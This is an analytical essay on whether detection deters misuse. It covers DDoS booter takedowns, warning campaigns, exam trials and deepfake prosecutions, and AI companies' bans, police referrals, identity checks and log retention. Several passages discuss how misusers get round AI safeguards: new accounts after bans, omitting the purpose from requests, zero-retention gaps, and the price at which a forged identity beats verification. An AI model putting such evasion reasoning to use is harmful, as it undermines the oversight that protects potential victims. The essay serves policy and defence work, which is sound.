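In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month, and many of the customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters often bounce the traffic off other people's badly configured servers. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that look badly configured, so they can count attacks without relying on victims to report them.

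*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these counts to compare several kinds of police action. Its model predicts weekly attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimates how far the actual number differed from the prediction after each event. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the coefficient was −0.393, which means attacks were e^−0.393, or about 0.675, times the expected number, a fall of 32%. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to two later waves of seizures, using four sources of attack data. The last two rows of the table give its results.

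| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: the hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other police actions | 40% | 8 weeks |
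| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 web addresses and make seven arrests | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 web addresses | No clear effect | None |

Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after two of them, but not after people who ran two other booters, Titaniumstresser and LizardStresser, were sentenced.

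Collier and colleagues first looked for weeks with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events, a method that can more easily mistake a coincidence for an effect of policing. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser raid, attacks fell clearly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia, where suspects have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. Timing was a bigger problem in 2022, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for that December as an upper limit.

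Even a real fall in attacks after police seize websites is partly due to incapacitation, because customers have lost their means of attack. A fall after a sentencing is better evidence of deterrence, because a sentencing doesn't close any websites.

After the 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, much of the business moved to the third, which ended up with about 60% of a recovering market. Collier and colleagues think that some booters also switched to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly and don't show up on the decoy servers. Those servers recorded attacks levelling off in 2019, while the booters' own counters showed attacks growing again.

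Of the 48 booters police seized in the 2022 wave, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. The revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, but the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers had found other suppliers or other methods.

### Advertisements aimed at customers

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to reach customers before they bought anything. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it ran Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American slope rose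 to 6.8. The comparison works only if many people attack targets in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. Vu and colleagues note that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and that its apparent effect vanished soon after it ended.

Later campaigns did not reproduce this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It took the change in attacks on each country during its campaign and subtracted the change in similar countries without ads. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal but rose by 29.6% during one of the Dutch campaigns. Even if none of the seven campaigns had any effect, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one statistically significant result.

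Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have come partly from home visits that the NCA was making to potential offenders at the same time. A visit shows potential offenders that the police know who they are, which an advertisement can't do. The later advertisements were also less threatening, since some appealed to conscience and did not mention the law.

### Attacks that moved to other countries

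The Convention on Cybercrime, which countries could join from 2001, was meant to help police pursue offenders across borders. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, studied denial-of-service attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They found that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but found no similar effect in countries that enforced it but opted out of its provisions on international cooperation. Similarly, insider trading laws did not benefit investors until someone was prosecuted.

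The convention displaced some attacks to countries that had not signed it, according to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2017). Attacks therefore fell less worldwide than in the countries that joined.

### Which online offenders responded

People who had not yet committed themselves responded most clearly. The visitors to the decoy pornography sites had clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity or impulse, and a one-sentence warning turned many of them away. They had no account and had given no name, so a warning can deter even anonymous users if they think someone might trace them. The effect may not last, because people who ignore a warning several times without consequences will probably stop believing it.

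Booter customers are amateurs too. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's address, and Vu and colleagues recorded none through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Many customers had wrongly believed that paying for an attack was legal. By 2023 that belief had become much rarer on HackForums, and more of the users who discussed the police feared arrest. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the NCA had also set up fake booters so that customers would worry that the next site they joined might belong to the police. But the number of attacks recovered despite the greater fear.

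Booter operators reacted to the seizures in different ways. Of the 48 services seized in December 2022, 23 never came back, and one operator wrote that illegal income had become too risky. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures mostly drive out weakly committed operators. Professional criminals such as ransomware gangs have more money and skill than most of these operators, so the booter results are a poor guide to how they would react.

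No AI company seems to have published a comparable trial with its own users, but one could easily adapt Prichard's design. When a classifier flags a request that isn't dangerous enough to block, the company could show a warning to half of the users, chosen at random, and an equally intrusive neutral message to the rest. It would have to look for reworded requests as well as repeated ones, because users who see a warning learn which request was flagged.

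## What happens now to people caught misusing AI?

Most people caught misusing AI lose an account, and the public record shows no further consequence. AI companies report a small number to the police, and journalists have traced very few of those cases to a criminal charge. Without trials, the evidence on deterrence consists of counts of enforcement actions, a handful of cases and one large study of banned accounts.

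### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
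| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Before that, the number of accounts Anthropic banned had fallen from 1.1 million in late 2024 to 690,000 in early 2025. The figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site dev.to.

The eightfold jump in bans in 2026 may overstate the growth in misuse. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rule about which countries may use Claude, and it doesn't say how many bans fall under each. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who wrote ransomware. More users, better detection, and people who return after a ban would also raise the total. A fraudster who opens 50 accounts and loses them all adds 50 to the count without having been deterred.

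About 3.5% of the banned users appealed, and Anthropic restored 42,000 of their accounts. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, which suggests that the extra bans were less accurate, though Anthropic may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. Since so few appealed, the number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000.

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for bans. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI disrupted and reported on between February 2024 and October 2025, including scammers, hackers and covert influence operations. OpenAI banned their accounts and sometimes shared what it had learned with partners. This is a count of the networks OpenAI chose to write about, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's millions of bans.

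### From a flag to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries' police received the referrals or how many led to arrests (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that was roughly one referral per million users, or fewer.

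According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 300 times its rate of police referrals. American law requires these reports, and the evidence is usually clear. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic filed in the same period, 12,614 came from software that matches files against the digital fingerprints of known images. No such fingerprints exist for threats, so a person has to decide whether the user is serious.

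A user can meet OpenAI's test of "imminent and credible" risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI passes a limited subset of flagged cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria that the company hasn't published.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the policy sets out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

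OpenAI has also been adding lighter sanctions. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Telling a parent takes little effort, but it may matter more to a 15-year-old than the ban does. Someone the user knows finds out, which is the informal consequence that Nagin thinks makes arrest a deterrent.

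The few people whose cases reach the police can face serious consequences even without a conviction. OpenAI cited a case from Brazil as an example of how its referrals work. A 36-year-old farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

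### The users Anthropic reported

Journalists have described three cases from 2026 in which Anthropic reported a user, with three different outcomes.

On a Friday in August, a user in the San Francisco case told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him, according to the San Francisco Standard, whose reporting Brinsa summarises.

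The second user was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early on 26 September she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and about 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human team reviewed and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and by 30 September prosecutors had charged her with a felony under a law that covers written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted hers as at least the third such conversation to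 reach the police since August.

On 24 November, a man in his forties in South Korea, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police identified him from his IP address and went to his flat in Namyangju on 2 December with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives, judged that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot (김, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*).

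These cases show that a company's report can lead authorities to a user within days of a message, even across a border. But these three people were easy to catch. They wrote their threats in plain words, and the accounts of their cases mention no false names or hidden locations. There is also no sign that Claude helped any of them prepare an attack. They got into trouble for what they told a chatbot, not for using one to write malware or run a scam. Neither company publishes how many people it has reported for fraud or hacking, or how many of those people have been convicted.

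A misuser can also be caught without the company noticing anything, because police already investigating a crime can ask for the suspect's conversations. Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) describes a series of drug killings in South Korea in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the fatal risks of mixing the drugs with alcohol. The police treated this as important evidence of intent. The article also cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 American criminal or civil cases in two years in which chatbot conversations became evidence.

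Government requests to OpenAI for account details and similar data rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026, when it also received 146 requests for content. Like bank reports, these records mainly raise the chance of punishment for crimes that someone has already noticed, such as murder or a large theft, and do little about a scam that nobody investigates.

### What went wrong before Tumbler Ridge

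The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-documented case in which a company caught a user and serious harm followed anyway. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the conversations behind the June 2025 ban described gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI told nobody, and on 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, before dying by suicide there.

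OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers in June had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral, and that it had to weigh public safety against users' privacy.

Detection worked in June 2025, when both the software and the reviewers picked out an account that deserved attention, but it failed later. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, yet it learned of the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened that account or what its conversations contained.

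The sanction was weak, whether or not anyone should have called the police. OpenAI banned one of the shooter's accounts, but the shooter had another. A user can get around a ban like this in a few minutes with another email address, and now knows to be more careful. Other people may evade bans with stolen or resold accounts, but the shooter apparently didn't need to.

Deterrence may never have been possible. If the shooter planned from the start to die in the attack, they were judgment-proof, meaning that no later punishment could have deterred them. The shooter learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed, and the attack still happened, though that doesn't prove that the ban had no effect on what the shooter thought or did in between.

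A referral could therefore have helped only by leading someone to intervene. Police can visit a home, look for weapons or bring in a doctor, which an AI company can't do. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack, and officers who visited in June might have found nothing to act on. That happened in Namyangju, even though the man had named his target and his method.

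OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts. It no longer expects a user to spell out a plan, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flags are.

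She says OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts the company had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review would take fairly little work, because reviewers have already read those cases, and it seems an obvious step whenever a threshold changes.

Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He has argued for one national threshold for alerting the police, instead of letting each company choose its own.

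### Why 832 banned accounts can't measure deterrence

The most detailed data on people caught misusing AI come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, giving 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. About two-thirds of the users (560) had Claude help them develop malware. Only 54 used it to get from one machine to another inside a network they had already broken into (lateral movement).

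Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The figures can't show that bans are failing to deter serious attackers, or that attackers have become bolder. Suppose that in the first half-year there are 1,000 low-risk misusers and 500 higher-risk ones, and the company catches and bans 20% of each group. That makes 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk bans, so a third of the banned users are higher-risk. At least three quite different changes would raise that share to 56%.

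| What changes in the second half-year | Low-risk users banned | Higher-risk users banned | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a ban discourages 600 of the low-risk misusers | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| The company catches 51% of higher-risk misusers instead of 20% | 200 | 255 | 56% |
| Higher-risk misusers increase from 500 to 1,275 | 200 | 255 | 56% |

In the first row, deterrence is working well on amateurs. In the second, the detector has improved but nobody has changed their behaviour. In the third, misuse has become much worse. The published percentage is the same in all three because it leaves out the misusers the company didn't catch and the people who decided not to try.

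The real data have further complications. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for cyber misuse that year, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. Users who did more probably left more detail. The risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could alter both which users get caught and how dangerous they look.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they think behaviour also changed, because requests shifted towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This is reasonable evidence that the attackers Anthropic catches now use Claude differently.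 It doesn't show how the bans affect the number of attackers, and the study was designed to help defenders rather than to measure that.

### What a would-be misuser can know

Someone thinking about misusing Claude or ChatGPT has very little information about the chance of getting caught. No company publishes the share of misuse that it catches, and none could do so accurately. OpenAI's 200 referrals don't help much. Assuming every referral was correct, OpenAI reported 10% of the users who seriously planned violence that quarter if there were 2,000 of them, and 1% if there were 20,000.

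Some users don't know that their chats are monitored. The woman in Florida told investigators that she used Claude as a "diary", and Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. The prospect of a felony charge can't have deterred her if she thought they were private.

Guru and colleagues found that 84% of the 832 hackers used Claude to help evade their victims' security systems. They evidently didn't want their victims to catch them, yet they used a service whose provider could read every line. They may have underestimated Anthropic's monitoring, or they may have understood it and not minded losing an account. Publicizing the monitoring would help in the first case, but only a heavier penalty would help in the second.

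News of arrests probably does more to deter misuse than any policy page. The Florida sheriff told the public that "you are never truly anonymous", and a Chinese newspaper reported the police visit in Namyangju within two days. People who hear only about users who got caught may overestimate the risk, as Danish taxpayers probably do with audits. But all of these stories are about threats of violence, so a fraudster learns little from them about his own risk of being caught. A more careful reader might learn to leave the purpose out of a request, which would give reviewers less evidence.

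According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company may notify users of the details of an enforcement decision and the reasons for it. OpenAI also says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. Enforcing rules privately may discourage that user from trying again, but it can't discourage anyone else.

### Data that could show an effect

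To measure deterrence, a company would first need a measure of misuse that doesn't change whenever its detectors improve. It could keep one old classifier running unchanged alongside the new ones and track what the old one finds. This would remove the problem in the second row of the table above, although misusers may slowly learn what the old classifier looks for.

Reviewing a random sample of accounts, as the Danish tax agency did, would also find misuse that no classifier flags. But in the earlier example, random checks cost $500,000 for each misuser found. To find 100 misusers at that rate, staff would have to read the conversations of a million people, nearly all of them innocent. Random review is therefore practical only for common kinds of misuse, or where software does most of the reading.

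A cheaper method is to compare two independent sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose classifiers identify 300 fraudsters, victims report 100, and 30 appear on both lists. The classifiers found 30% of the fraudsters whom victims reported, so they probably found about 30% of all fraudsters, which puts the total at about 1,000. If the fraudsters whom victims report are also easier for classifiers to detect, the true number is higher.

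A company with a stable measure could look for changes after a well-publicised arrest, as the Cambridge researchers did with police raids on booters. It could also compare places where an arrest was widely reported with places where it wasn't. The effect of one arrest for a threat would probably be too small to detect, but a series of fraud prosecutions might have a detectable effect.

Experiments would give clearer answers, and OpenAI is already introducing measures that it could test. Besides ending chats and pausing accounts, it announced interventions in November that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*). OpenAI could first introduce such a measure for a random half of eligible users. For account pauses, it could tell half of the paused users that another violation may lead to a permanent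 ban and a police referral, and give the rest no reason. Both groups would lose access for the same time, so any later difference in misuse would come from the threat. The company would also have to count misuse on the users' other accounts, or it would mistake ban evasion for good behaviour.

Publishing even simple counts would be an improvement. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including bans, chats ended or referrals by country, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) found no definition of the "warning signs" that trigger the new restrictions. The most useful number for judging deterrence would be the share of banned users who come back, broken down by the reason for the ban. OpenAI already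 tries to detect these users, so it could publish how many it finds.

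## Which AI users have enough to lose?

Most misusers lose very little if they are banned, but some AI users could also lose a job, a degree or a licence. They often work under their own names or harm people who know them, so an investigator who finds the misuse can usually identify them. These users should therefore be the most likely to be deterred by detection alone.

| User | Possible gain from misuse | Likely sanction | Who can impose it | Evidence that detection deters |
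|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on a company account | Money for confidential data | Dismissal, a lawsuit | Employer, courts | Analogy with exams and tax |
| Student | A better grade | A failed course, expulsion | School or university | Trials of exam monitoring |
| Licensed professional | Extra fees, saved time | Loss of the licence | Licensing body | Analogy only |
| Registered firm | Profit, an advantage over a rival | Fines, lost contracts, lost access | Courts, regulators, customers, the AI company | Analogy with tax and banking |
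| Maker of sexual deepfakes of an acquaintance | Revenge, gratification, leverage for extortion | Prison, exposure to friends and family | Courts | A few early prosecutions |

### Employees, professionals and firms

An employer knows who is behind each login and can fire them, a far heavier penalty than an AI company can impose. Employers will also soon receive more of the AI companies' warnings. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system in which business customers will keep their own logs. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse over a rolling period and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them and decide what to do. An employee who wanted to sell a client list could use a chatbot at home instead, but would first have to get the list out of the company's systems, which the employer can also monitor.

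The flags help much less when the firm itself is misusing the AI. If managers have approved the use of AI to break into a rival's network, the warning goes to the people who ordered the break-in. Courts and regulators can still punish a registered firm, because it has a legal name and usually some assets. But Ecuador's tax authority knew the names of the firms it wrote to, and most ignored it because no credible sanction followed. A firm set up only to gain access to a model may have nothing to lose.

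Licensed professionals should be the easiest to deter. Suppose a licence adds $90,000 a year to its holder's earnings, and the holder expects to work for another ten years. Losing it costs about $900,000, so a 0.22% chance of losing it is enough to outweigh a gain of $2,000. For the employee in the earlier example, who stood to lose $60,000, the chance had to be 3.3%. However, the licence only matters if the licensing body hears about the misuse. If the AI company closes the account and tells nobody, the professional loses only the account, as any other user would.

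### What exam trials found

The best experimental evidence on people who can't hide their names comes from students, because universities can vary monitoring at random and know who sat where. Rincke compared the multiple-choice answers of undergraduates who sat next to each other with those of undergraduates who sat apart. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs had copied. Close monitoring eliminated the copying, while asking students to sign a declaration of honesty doubled it. AI companies also ask some users for signed attestations, which may do little unless someone checks them.

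A supervisor who stands nearby makes copying harder as well as riskier. *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, a randomised trial, tested something closer to a detection-only safeguard. Telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect. But when teachers told students that they had been caught cheating and were now on a watch list, later attempts to cheat fell by at least 65%. In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin sent a warning to a random half of the students they had identified as cheaters in earlier exams, and their preliminary results also show that the warning worked.

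An AI company could send the same kind of message to a named user. "We noticed this request and are watching this account" is likely to work better than a general statement that the company monitors for misuse. It should also work better on a student or an employee than on someone who can open a new account under another name. But the company can only send a personal warning after a first offence, so it may deter someone who cheats every term but comes too late to stop someone who needed only one exploit.

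Monitoring and punishment also seem to strengthen each other, as they do in Becker's formula. Romania introduced cameras in its high school leaving exam, where cheating was widespread, and threatened teachers and students with punishment. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) found that the cameras made the threats more effective. A news account of the study, *Who lost the most marks when cheating was stopped?*, attributes up to half of the fall in pass rates to the cameras, and credits the campaign's success to the combination of cameras, a real threat of punishment and heavy media coverage.

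Not every trial found an effect. *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams* (Hylton, Levy and Dringus, 2016) compared students who were watched by webcam during online exams with students who were not. The unwatched students felt they had more opportunity to cheat, but their scores were only slightly higher, and the difference could have been due to chance. Scores measure cheating only indirectly, since a student can cheat and still do badly.

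These trials are direct evidence about students who cheat, but they apply to other misuse of AI only by analogy. In the trials, the university could see the work or the student. It can't see what a student asks a chatbot from a private account, so a student who wouldn't dare to cheat in front of a camera may feel safe using AI for an essay at home.

### Sexual deepfakes of people they know

When someone makes a sexual deepfake of an acquaintance, the police often have a short list of suspects. The victim can also report the crime, so detection doesn't depend on the AI company. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a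 minor.

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the federal prosecutor's press release, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He also demanded nude photographs from their mothers. One victim confided in him as a sympathetic friend while he was harassing her.

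Local police questioned Strahler two days after that woman contacted them, and they say he confessed. They arrested him for a local offence and served him with an order to stay away from her. About three months later, her co-worker began receiving the images. The messages continued after another police warning and stopped only when federal agents arrested Strahler. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

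The case is poor evidence for or against the law's deterrent effect. Strahler began months before the Act existed, and prosecutors are most likely to pursue people whom milder sanctions have failed to stop. The 15 years also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so someone who publishes one deepfake of an adult faces a much lighter sentence. The case does show that being quickly identified and arrested doesn't deter everyone, even among offenders whose victims know them.

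In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged two more men. One, from New Jersey, allegedly published at least 240 albums of AI-generated pornography of famous women, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). Beck reports that the FBI identified him by matching his profile picture on the site with his driving licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly altered graduation photographs from a high school yearbook. Both cases are pending.

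Beck thinks the Act is useful against prolific offenders but doubts that it will prevent isolated cases between former partners or classmates. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) also warn that these cases are getting harder to prosecute. Some people in isolated cases do go to prison, such as a man who received two years and two months for making deepfake pornography of his sister-in-law, according to Talker News' *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law* (2026). But victims can only report images they know about, and the federal offence is publishing an image, so a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself runs little risk.

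Better monitoring by the leading AI companies would probably have changed little for Strahler's victims. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models, which Beck takes as a sign that he sought out tools made for adult content. The threat of punishment has to come from victims and the police, whichever tool the offender used.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks could give more users something to lose. The anonymous fraudster in the earlier example faced an expected sanction of $120, because investigators had only a 2% chance of identifying him. If he had proved his identity when he signed up, and that raised the chance to 90%, the expected sanction would be

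0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $60,000 = $5,400,

which is well above his $2,000 gain.

AI companies have gone furthest with such checks in cybersecurity, where honest and dishonest users ask for the same things. As Guru and colleagues explain, Anthropic blocks plainly prohibited work, such as ransomware development, in real time. It uses the three levels of its Cyber Verification Program for risky work that defenders also do.

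| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

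Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

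Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, so its information about an applicant's identity and record is close to third-party reporting. The purpose of each task is still mostly self-reported. An in-house testing team, for example, does its own confirming that someone with authority over the target has approved every test.

After admitting a user, the programme relies on retained data and on people who review automated flags. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level, and the safeguards on biology don't change. An approved tester can get help that the classifiers would deny to an unapproved user, but Anthropic knows who received it.

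OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and sign in with a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID and the kind of customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Daybreak Red, which allows more offensive work, takes applications only from organisations. Approved users must switch on the looser safeguards and may use them only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

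Vetting also makes the AI company's own sanctions heavier. Unlike an ordinary user, a testing firm can't easily start again under a new name, because it would lose its registration and its record. If losing access would cost the firm $50,000 in delayed work, a 4% chance of losing it offsets a $2,000 gain from misuse, even without a court penalty. This conclusion comes from Becker's formula rather than from a measured fall in misuse among vetted users.

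### What the logs add

Verifying a user's name is of little use if nobody can find out what that user did. Logs let reviewers connect requests from different days, and they preserve evidence for an employer or the police. They can also show that someone other than the owner is using an account.

By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Its staff can't normally read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says a small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each viewing is logged in a record they can't alter. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for API users for up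 to 30 days by default.

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the AI company doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Eligible business customers can get such a contract from OpenAI and, for a limited time, from Anthropic for Fable 5.2, for use in their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still work, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately. A reviewer therefore couldn't connect a request for a hospital exploit with a later question about ransoms. The company also has no conversation to show an investigator.

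Both companies are trying to recover some of this. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, uses software to look for patterns across stored conversations that OpenAI's staff can't read. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which may be enough to decide on a sanction. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing. That notice would alert a dishonest firm, though not necessarily a dishonest employee. In banking, the ban on tipping off is meant to prevent this kind of warning.

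An organisation that Anthropic has exempted from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models can also use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention. Some of the users who face the fewest blocks may therefore also leave the fewest records, so preventing misuse by them has to depend mostly on vetting them before they get access.

### Forged and borrowed identities

A misuser doesn't have to apply under his own name. Let x be the price of a false identity that passes the check. The fraudster can use his real name and face an expected sanction of $5,400, or pay x and go back to facing $120. He will choose whichever is cheaper, so for a single scam the check deters him only if

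x + $120 > $2,000,

or when a false identity costs more than $1,880.

He may be able to use the same identity for several scams, depending on how often the company detects them. If the company notices half of his scams and closes the account each time, an identity lasts for two scams on average and has to cost more than $3,760 to deter him. If the company notices only one scam in 20, an identity lasts for about 20 scams and would have to cost nearly $40,000. Checks at entry are therefore much weaker without good monitoring afterwards.

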